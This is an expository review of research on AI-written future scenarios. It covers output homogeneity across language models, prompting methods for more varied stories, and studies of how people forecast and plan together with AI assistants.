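Readers' ratings of plausibility can help remove nonsense, but they are a poor way to rank scenarios. Readers often find surprising scenarios implausible, even though a scenario may be written to surprise them. Extra detail can also make an unlikely scenario easier to believe.

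Testers could measure how specific a risk is, without asking for opinions, by hiding the name of the technology and having people guess which one the risk belongs to. Few people would be able to guess that "Social fragmentation undermines collective action" comes from the chatbot companion's list. The risk that a child reports abuse only to a toy would be easy to place.

It is harder to tell what a set of scenarios leaves out. Testers can compare it with a checklist, as with the 50 media harms, but this will not reveal anything that the checklist's makers also missed. The overlap between two separate lists gives a rough estimate of how many risks are missing from both. Suppose a model lists 30 risks and a group of people lists 18, with nine in common. The model has found half of the people's risks. If it has also found half of all the risks, there are about 60 in total, and 21 are on neither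 list. This assumes that the lists are independent and that all risks are equally easy to find. If people and models tend to list the same well-known risks, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

Testers could backtest a model's predictions of harms from a technology already in use. They would ask a model with an early knowledge cutoff to list the technology's risks, then count how many of the harms people later reported were on the list. They would have to limit the number of entries and reject vague ones, because a long list of general problems would match almost any harm. The test would also be a poor measure of how well the model predicts slow social changes, which rarely appear as separate incidents.

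The most useful way to check a story about a policy may be to forecast each of its steps. Mary's story happens only if a publisher labels the article, a reader notices the label, and the label makes her look for other views. If publishers labeled 60% of AI-written articles, readers noticed 30% of the labels, and 20% of those who noticed one looked for other views, someone reading an AI-written article would behave like Mary 3.6% of the time, or about once in 28 articles. These percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones.

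## Why generated futures resemble one another

Critics of AI-written futures say that the scenarios all tell the same story and that the results are clichés. Researchers have to compare scenarios to detect this repetition, because it doesn't show when they are read one at a time. They can test the claim if they define it without appealing to taste. A model's scenarios are homogeneous if the same plots, characters, dates or endings recur across separate runs, or across different models, more often than in human writing on the same subject. Human writing is the baseline because people repeat one another too.

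### Counting the different futures

Suppose a planner asks a model for a scenario of AI in 2035 in 100 separate runs and sorts the results by plot. Sixty describe an accident that leads to strict regulation, 20 describe mass unemployment, 10 a conflict between the United States and China, 5 an investment crash, and 5 a slow and uneventful spread of AI. If she picks two scenarios at random, the chance that they share a plot is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.415. Dividing 1 by 0.415 gives about 2.4, so her set is as repetitive as one with 2.4 equally common plots, although it contains five. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) uses nearly the same calculation, known as Simpson's index, to measure how often characters share a name.

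The result depends on how she sorts the stories. If the accident and the conflict both end in a treaty, sorting by ending would group them together and lower the number to about 1.9. She could easily miss rare plots, which may be the ones she most needs. With ten runs, she would have a 60% chance of never seeing the investment crash. With four, she would have a 13% chance of seeing only the accident.

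### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues present the best-known evidence that different models give similar answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, 22% of which involved hypothetical scenarios. They gave 100 of the requests to 25 models, 50 times each. To compare the answers, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

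When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

These numbers make the answers look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to one request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. In answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, they found that pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. Some convergence remains, but a score of 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers contain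 the same idea.

Counting ideas gives clearer evidence. In their main example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, and the answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers from the original study's models and 80% of those from 15 newer models. Weaving appeared in only 3% of the original answers, so the models had one dominant cliché and many rare alternatives. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

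Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river of time is one of the oldest metaphors, so people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

### Comparisons with human stories

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) compared fiction written by models with fiction written by people. In its opening example, GPT-4 continued a very short story by Franz Kafka 100 times. The narrator, lost on his way to the station, asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's continuations resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 of them the policeman tells the narrator to take the second left, and in 16 he mentions a bakery.

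The main experiment used 50 stories from an online writing forum, 50 plot summaries of television episodes, and versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same openings. The researchers cut each story into short segments. After each segment, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 checked whether they contained the story's next events. Events from the models' stories recurred often, while those from the human stories rarely did. Events from Llama 3's stories recurred in GPT-4's continuations almost as often as in Llama 3's own.

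This shows that the two models share a set of plots that people use much less. It does not show that people are original, because every alternative continuation came from a model. If a hundred people had written the same ending and the models never had, each person's ending would still have scored as unique.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, avoided this problem by comparing human stories with one another. They took 44 prompts from the same kind of forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. To reduce copying, they chose only human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. In each test, a judge read a reference story and two candidates, then chose the candidate whose narrative was more similar to the reference. An automated method made most of the judgements, and on a sample of 100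 tests it agreed with human judges 82% of the time.

When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate won 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When the reference and one candidate were written by people, the human candidate won only 30.8% of the time, so a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This could happen if the models write something like an average story, just as points around the edge of a circle are mostly farther from one another than from the centre. Any single story from a model may therefore seem perfectly good, and the similarity becomes apparent only when someone reads several.

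The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since the two human stories came from different people, and one person answering the same prompt twice might also repeat themselves. But stories from different models were still similar. When the reference was one model's story and the candidates were a human story and another model's story, the human story was picked as the closer match only 9% to 17% of the time. A group is also the right comparison for a planner considering replacing a group of people with a model.

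The most striking figures are for repeated words. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 20,000 times, with no further instructions. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88% of the stories. Half contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias, a name roughly 900 times more frequent in these stories than in contemporary novels. Such a bare prompt invites a default answer. A more specific request, such as one for a scenario about AI in hospitals, would not produce the same story, but the model may have a default hospital scenario too.

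### What is known about stories of AI

Most of this evidence concerns fiction in general, so applying it to AI futures is an inference. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) is more relevant because it compared crowdsourced stories about artificial humans with stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For one prompt, GPT-3.5 named the artificial human Ava ten times. Ava is the android in the film *Ex Machina*, and in seven stories Ava's creator or lover was named Alex, like the film's director, Alex Garland. The GPT stories also often named the creator Victor, as in *Frankenstein*. These names suggest that the models borrowed from well-known fiction about AI, although they don't prove that the models borrowed the plots too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old.

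GPT-4 also tends to write about the same few media harms, and Llama 3.3's predicted dates for scientific advances cluster together. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) bases its finding on stories by GPT-4o mini. If scenarios also favour stability, they will leave out many of the disruptions that planners want to examine.

A direct test would be to give several models and several groups of people the same instructions for writing scenarios of AI's future. Readers who did not know who wrote each scenario would then sort the scenarios by cause, main actors, date and ending, and calculate the effective number of each.

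### Where the sameness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing more probable tokens more often. Every run on the same prompt starts from the same probabilities. Early choices also limit later ones. If a scenario opens with an accident at a power company, an inquiry and a new law are natural next steps, so a small bias at the start can decide most of the plot.

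This only partly explains the repetition, because a model that reproduced the full range of its training text would still write varied stories. Chat models fail to reproduce a range of answers even in very simple cases. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model to produce answers in stated proportions. For every set of proportions tested, the model gave a single answer in more than 94% of calls. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that chat models gave their top choice far more probability than the known odds justified.

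#### Training on people's preferences

Some of this narrowing comes from post-training, in which developers train a model first on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, and that training then exaggerates this preference. If several answers are equally good, their model of the process gives

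new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where α is how strongly raters reward typical text, and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a scenario has three equally good endings, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before this training. With γ = 3, they become 78%, 17% and 5%. The raters never had to dislike the rarer endings. A slight preference for the familiar one was enough.

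Zhang and colleagues tested for the preference on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability an untuned model gave it. The more typical answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero.

However, their own measurements suggest that preference training is not the main cause. On a poetry task, one model's variety score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after training on example answers, and then to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. Some of that early loss may be harmless, because an untuned model can also get a high variety score by writing nonsense. Thennal D K and Hatzel left an untuned model out of their study because its stories were incoherent.

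They did find a difference between the two stages. They tested three versions of a small model, and the one without preference training repeated itself least. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, also made that version's output more varied but hardly changed the output of the other two.

#### The stock of stories about AI

Models are also trained on many stories about AI, including ones about rebellious robots, androids who fall in love, and scientists who lose control of their creations. Generated futures could plausibly repeat the most common of these stories, but the studies of sameness have not tested this for AI plots, and the lighthouse stories are a reason for caution.

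Hamilton and Mimno could trace those stories because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of OLMo 3, one of the four model families they used. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training stages, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The words were even rarer in the web text from the first stage. The frequency of lighthouse stories in the training data therefore doesn't explain why OLMo writes about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both frequent in the other stories, and towards the few stories that are safe. If this is right, the default AI future might be the least objectionable one in the training data, which need not be the most common. Researchers could search the same data for AI plots.

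It is also unclear why models from different companies agree. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. The researchers could not check this because most companies keep their training data private.

### Ways to get more variety

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability, and can also ask for every probability to be below 10%. In one test, the story had to begin "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, a model wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

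People rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One text per request | Several in a list | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, while for stories it came from adding probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities had little or no advantage over a plain list on questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the possible ones with a plain list and 87% with probabilities. Someone who wants varied scenarios should therefore at least ask for several at once, and adding probabilities takes little extra effort.

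The stated probabilities reflect how typical each answer is. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the names of American states, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. A scenario marked 8% is therefore an unusual answer for the model, and the figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the events will happen.

#### Asking for something different

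Telling a model to be original has mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five made the answers' embeddings more varied. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The share of answers with no identifiable idea also rose, from 20% to around 40%, so some of the extra variety may have been vagueness.

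Thennal D K and Hatzel also gave each model all the previous stories for a prompt, including other models' stories, and asked for a new one as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves somewhat less, but their stories were still much closer to one another than to human ones.

Banning particular clichés may only produce new ones. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of forbidden names, the models overused other names, many of which were not real names. Tracking how often each name had appeared worked better. The model wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. A program chose among them, avoiding names that had already appeared often. Across 20 models, this reduced the average chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. A planner could keep a similar count of causes and endings, although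 these are harder to recognise than names, and changing an ending may require changes to the whole story.

#### Perspectives, grids and several models

Another common method assigns the model a perspective, such as a union leader's or an investor's. Survey experiments suggest that a model playing a single character often repeats the same answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 57 of 100 combinations of a character and a question produced the same answer in all 50 calls. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that a model never varied its answer on between 6 and 17 questions, depending on the group whose members it was playing, compared with 10 questions when it had no assigned character.

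This is a serious fault in a simulated opinion poll, where liberals should disagree with one another. It matters less for scenarios, because a planner can accept a union leader who always says the same thing as long as the investor says something else. Fröhling and colleagues gave their simulated participants attitudes meant to produce this kind of difference. But different perspectives help the planner only if they lead to different events, and not if the union leader and the investor describe the same accident in different tones.

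A planner can control the events more directly with a grid of driving forces. The planner chooses two uncertain forces, such as whether AI progress is fast or slow and whether a few companies or many control it, and asks for one scenario for each of the four combinations, or eight with a third force. The premises must then differ, whatever the model would write by default. In the invented set of 100 scenarios, requiring 20 of each of the five plots would raise the effective number of plots from 2.4 to 5.

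The evidence for grids is indirect. Barnett and colleagues got a wider range of stories from GPT-4 by naming each media harm in turn, though the model still strayed from some of the harms. A model could also follow all four premises but end every story with a scandal, a public inquiry and a new regulator. To check for this, the planner could remove the opening of each scenario and ask a colleague which combination the rest belongs to.

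Using several models adds some variety, but less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues' two models shared most of their plots, and lighthouses recurred in stories from all four of Hamilton and Mimno's models. Still, in Thennal D K and Hatzel's tests, stories from most models resembled other stories from the same model more than stories from different models. So five scenarios from five models are probably a better start than five from one, but they should not count as five independent opinions.

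Generating many versions and selecting among them also works. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 versions of each part of a story and kept the most unusual one each time. This made the story clearly more original by their measure, but it took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model, and the human story for the same prompt still scored higher.

### Whether repetition matters

Human-written scenarios can be formulaic too. Machine rebellion, mass unemployment and an age of plenty were stock futures long before chatbots. Xu and colleagues also found that prompts that produced less original stories from GPT-4 tended to produce less original stories from people, with a correlation of 0.48, so the lack of originality is partly due to the prompts. The human stories in these studies came mostly from hobby writers on a forum, and Thennal D K and Hatzel used only stories with at least 100 reader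 votes. Professional scenario teams might be more or less repetitive than these writers.

Even if every team follows a formula, the formulas may differ. Ten organisations that hire ten different consultants may each overlook something, but probably not all the same thing. If all ten use the same model, or models with similar tendencies, they are more likely to overlook the same thing, and comparing their results won't reveal it.

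A familiar scenario may still be correct. Some plots are common because many people have thought about the subject and reached the same conclusion, and an original scenario can be silly. Repetition is therefore no evidence against a scenario, but it is hardly any evidence for it. If 60 of 100 runs end in an accident, all 100 still come from the same model, and its tendency to produce accidents may come from a small part of its training data. Retraining the model on different examples could reduce the 60 accidents to 20 without any change in the outside world.

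A planner who thinks the accident is the most likely future can ask for a forecast of it and prepare for it first. She needs only one or two scenarios about it, and can use the rest of the set for futures she has not yet considered.

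## People forecasting and planning with AI help

Most people who ask a language model about the future combine its answer with their own judgement. This is worth doing if the result is better than what either the person or the model would produce alone. Few studies compare the result with both, and the best-known experiment doesn't compare it with either.

### The assistant experiment

For *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the dollar–rouble exchange rate, the computing rate of the Bitcoin network and the number of AI papers posted to a preprint site in December. Everyone could chat with an AI assistant. Two groups had GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, without web search. In one group it was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and in the other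 to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that was instructed not to give forecasts.

The table shows the average error, in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
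| GPT-4 Turbo, poor instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The good assistant reduced users' error by 24% and the poor one by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. Its own answer to the question about the number of AI papers was more than four times the true number, but people who used it had about 30% less error on that question than the control group.

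Perhaps many people had no idea of the right order of magnitude, so even a bad estimate gave them somewhere to start. Some seem to have answered the Bitcoin question with its price in dollars instead of the network's computing rate, a mistake that was less common among users of the poor assistant. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers tried leaving it out only after seeing the results, so it is unclear which assistant was better. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a model may have made people think harder, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment does not isolate the cause.

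The control group also had a model, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have done alone. The researchers did not score the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale as people's, so nobody knows whether the people forecast better than GPT-4 Turbo alone. They also warned that any human contribution might be temporary, as in chess, where they said a human partner helped computers for only about ten years.

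AI help can also make individuals' forecasts more accurate but the group's forecast less accurate. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the poor assistant lowered the average person's error but raised the researchers' measure of the group's error from 0.15 to 0.28. A mistake that everyone copies from one assistant doesn't cancel out in a group forecast the way people's separate mistakes partly do. This result is fragile, because the group with the poor assistant did best when all six questions were included. But *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites another experiment in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate.

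### People, models and both together

A more recent pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), compared people alone, models alone and people with models. People discussed questions from the prediction market Polymarket in teams of three, but each person gave their own forecasts. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time scores 25.

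| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Average of four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Ming emphasises the nine people who reasoned with the model, because they did better than any of the four models alone. But Ming didn't sort people by how they had worked until afterwards, and the nine may come from as few as three teams. Ming also claims that they matched or beat the market, although their score was slightly worse than the market's.

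Looking at all 42 people who had AI together avoids the problem of sorting them. Their average score was about 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 for people without AI and much worse than the models' 5.5. Most of them would have scored better by submitting a model's forecast unchanged. Even the people who supposedly adopted the model's answer did worse than the weakest model did on its own (7.1), so they must have changed its answers or asked in a way that produced worse ones.

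The people who used the model to check a prior guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to support their reasoning rather than to challenge it. Intelligence test scores predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among those with it. Among those with AI, a tendency to consider other people's perspectives modestly predicted accuracy.

Ming also tried to prevent copying by giving 30 other people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. In this group, 30% reasoned with the model, compared with 21% in the main group, but each percentage represents just nine people. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10.

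### The venture tournament

Researchers can avoid these problems by collecting human and AI forecasts separately and merging them afterwards. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, did this with 30 American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter. Models and people read the same anonymous summaries, of about 500 words each, and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers registered the predictions before the fundraising ended, which ruled out leakage.

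Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, and its choices produced a ranking. A group of 346 managers judged three pairs each, and the researchers combined their judgments into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera, without using AI or search engines.

The ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results. The correlation was 0.19 for the managers' joint ranking and between 0.04 and 0.45 for the investors' rankings. Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, which was worse than Gemini alone. Merging Gemini's ranking with GPT-5 Mini's gave 0.77, but the gain could easily be due to chance.

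The investor probably did not help because their ranking contained almost no useful information that Gemini's lacked. For an equal mix of the two rankings to score 0.67, the correlation between them must have been about 0.58. The best possible weighting would then have given the investor's ranking only about 5% of the weight, and the result would have been practically the same as Gemini's ranking alone.

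However, nobody knew in advance that Gemini would do best. The models' average correlation was about 0.51, not far above the best investor's, and Anthropic's Claude models were near the bottom. A firm that had chosen Claude might have gained from adding the investor. The models' ranking on a second set of 26 projects was only moderately similar. The gap between Gemini and the best investor was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

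The managers also did much better on a measure that matters more to someone choosing investments. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. Despite their poor overall ranking, the managers identified the few projects that raised most of the money about as well as several leading models did.

Nobody in the tournament worked with a model, so it does not show what investors would do after reading a model's analysis. The investors also had only information that the models had, whereas in practice they might have met the founders or tried the product.

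### When averaging helps

Suppose a person and a model each forecast how many months an AI system will take to pass a test, and it takes 12.

| | Person | Model | Average | Squared errors, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in opposite directions | 18 | 8 | 13 | 36, 16 and 1 |
| Errors in the same direction | 18 | 20 | 19 | 36, 64 and 49 |

For any two forecasts,

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (half the gap between the forecasts)²

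This gives 26 − 25 = 1 in the first row and 50 − 1 = 49 in the second. The error from averaging is therefore never larger than the expected error from picking one of the two forecasts at random, and any improvement comes entirely from disagreement between them. But averaging can still be worse than using the better forecaster, as in the second row.

Over many questions, the result depends on how correlated the two forecasters' errors are. If their typical errors are a and b and the correlation is ρ, the average has a mean squared error of (a² + b² + 2ρab)/4. The second column of the table assumes the two are equally good. The third shows how much larger the weaker forecaster's typical error can be before averaging does worse than the better forecaster alone.

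| Correlation of errors | Squared error left after averaging | Largest tolerable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% |

Forecasters who rely on the same sources will tend to be near the bottom of this table, and so will similar models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that xAI's Grok 4 was unusually valuable in combinations because its forecasts were less like the others'.

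Someone who knows their own track record and the model's can give the weaker forecaster less weight, but a new model may not have a track record. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that a person can still find a rule for using the model's forecasts that is guaranteed to help if those forecasts are at least somewhat informative and their errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more informative model or a less accurate person.

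Byun and Wilder then found that people's errors had a correlation with a GPT-5 model's errors of 0.22 for predictions about social-science experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench. The ForecastBench figure is doubtful, because the people's mean squared error was 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by always answering 50%. Superforecasters did so much better on ForecastBench that the data may contain a mistake.

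Forecasters' errors on yes-or-no questions can also be highly correlated without the forecasters sharing any information. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Two people who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they used entirely different sources.

### Superforecasters with AI

Good Judgment argues that combining superforecasters with AI works best. In early 2026, it cited superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench's market questions, where their error score was about a third lower than the best AI system's. It also argued that people are needed to ask the right questions, and that AI systems rely on past patterns when data are sparse and conditions are changing.

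Superforecasters' lead over AI systems, which has since disappeared, didn't show that the two would do better together. A direct test of this would have superforecasters answer questions with and without AI, and compare both sets of answers with the AI's own. Good Judgment cites no such test. Metaculus's professional forecasters, who may have AI help, are only about as accurate as the bots' combined forecasts.

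Mixing AI forecasts with market prices gives some indirect evidence on whether AI can help people forecast, since prices mostly reflect the judgement of human traders. On heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that the best mix gave their AI forecaster about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either the AI or the market, even though the AI alone had done slightly worse than the market. On market questions from ForecastBench, however, the mix did worse than the AI alone.

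Tao and colleagues found no gain over the market. The market had a Brier score of 0.176 (lower is better), the average of four models scored 0.219, and a mix with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179. Because the models were considerably less accurate than the market, they could have improved on its forecasts only if their errors had been quite different from the market's.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites two more favourable studies. In one, models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, possibly just because the human forecast was better than theirs. In the other, groups that mixed people and models did better than groups of only people or only models. The second study is better evidence for combining the two, but it does not show that the people should be superforecasters.

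### Combining forecasts of AI progress

Human and AI forecasters have both tended to expect AI milestones later than they happened, and averaging their forecasts can't correct this shared error. Averaging can only reduce mistakes that differ between forecasters, such as missing an important article or using the wrong version of a test.

Suppose a person's and a model's forecasts of a date are each six months too late on average, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of four months. Each forecast has a mean squared error of 6² + 4² = 52. Averaging the two halves the random part but leaves the shared part, giving 36 + 8 = 44. The mean squared error falls by only 15%, but would have fallen by half without the shared delay. The two forecasts will usually be within a few months of each other, which may give their users too much confidence in the date.

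People and models already rely on much of the same evidence about AI, and a person who reads a model's forecast before making their own will be even less independent of it. Writing down a forecast first avoids this, but Ming's results suggest that then asking the model only to check it is risky. It is safer for the person to ask for the model's forecast without revealing their own, and to keep both so they can score each separately from the combination.

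It may also help to give each forecaster different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes work in which models given different evidence avoided herding and made more substantive revisions than models given the same evidence. To forecast AI progress, a model might extrapolate benchmark scores while a person asks engineers what is delaying new data centres. Their errors would probably differ more than if both started from METR's chart.

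Results from other subjects may not apply to forecasting AI. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a large field experiment in retail, in which AI alone did best on uncertain, short-range forecasts and human help improved accuracy on stable, long-range ones. Most important questions about AI are long-range but concern an unstable field, so they match neither type.

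### Writing scenarios together

Studies of scenario writing with AI examine how people work and what they think of the results. In *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025) identified three ways innovation managers used ChatGPT. Some delegated the whole task, some sought confirmation of what they already believed, and others looked for information to support their own thinking. These choices affected the depth and variety of the scenarios, and whether ChatGPT challenged or reinforced the managers' assumptions.

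The first two patterns resemble those of Ming's participants who adopted the model's answer or used it to check a guess. Managers who delegate will probably get the model's usual story, while those who seek confirmation may get a more polished version of their own. The study did not measure which pattern led to better decisions.

#### A recycling workshop in Sweden

People who help to make a scenario may be more willing to act on it. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tested a way to involve people, at a workshop for ten managers of a municipal energy and waste company in Borås. Two groups of managers chose directions for trends such as product design, energy prices and who manages waste. ChatGPT turned each group's choices into a scenario set in 2045, which the managers then discussed.

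Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. On average, they rated their agreement that they had begun to feel ownership of the scenario at 3.8 out of 5, and that ChatGPT had added value at 4.3. The managers were at a presentation while the facilitators wrote the prompts, so any sense of ownership came from choosing the trends and discussing the results. The study had no group that worked without ChatGPT, and a scenario written by a person might have produced the same feeling.

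Half of the respondents thought the scenario they had helped create captured the future best. Persson and colleagues take this to mean that participation did not bias people towards their own scenario. But with four scenarios to choose from, only about a quarter would have picked their own by chance. Six people are too few to show whether there was a bias. A more useful finding was that ChatGPT had described some trends as good news when some of the managers considered them bad, which started a discussion.

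#### Challenging a company's assumptions

In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe two companies that used AI in a scenario method developed at Oxford. The method starts with what they call the ghost scenario, the future that a company's current strategy assumes. Managers choose a few of its assumptions to challenge, and the team then builds plausible futures in which those assumptions prove wrong.

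Fazer, a Finnish food company, found 15 assumptions by interviewing senior managers. It had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting its own emissions. In one of the new scenarios, those efforts failed and the crops Fazer depends on suffered badly, which led managers to consider the effects on suppliers and customers.

The British insurer Unum Limited used the method to examine AI's effect on employment. Its executives had expected moderate disruption. At a workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create skilled jobs or that it would displace many workers. They then worked out how events could lead to each outcome by 2040. A language model wrote up the results as stories, which the team turned into three-minute videos.

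In both cases, people chose the assumptions and AI helped with research and writing. Unum's team asked the model for arguments for and against an assumption, with links to sources, and then read the sources itself. Fazer had outside experts review the scenarios.

Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI halved the time to produce the stories and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40% at Unum. Two of the four authors work at the companies, and neither company ran the exercise without AI for comparison. The companies might have questioned the same assumptions without AI, because the method required managers to list them before anyone wrote a scenario.
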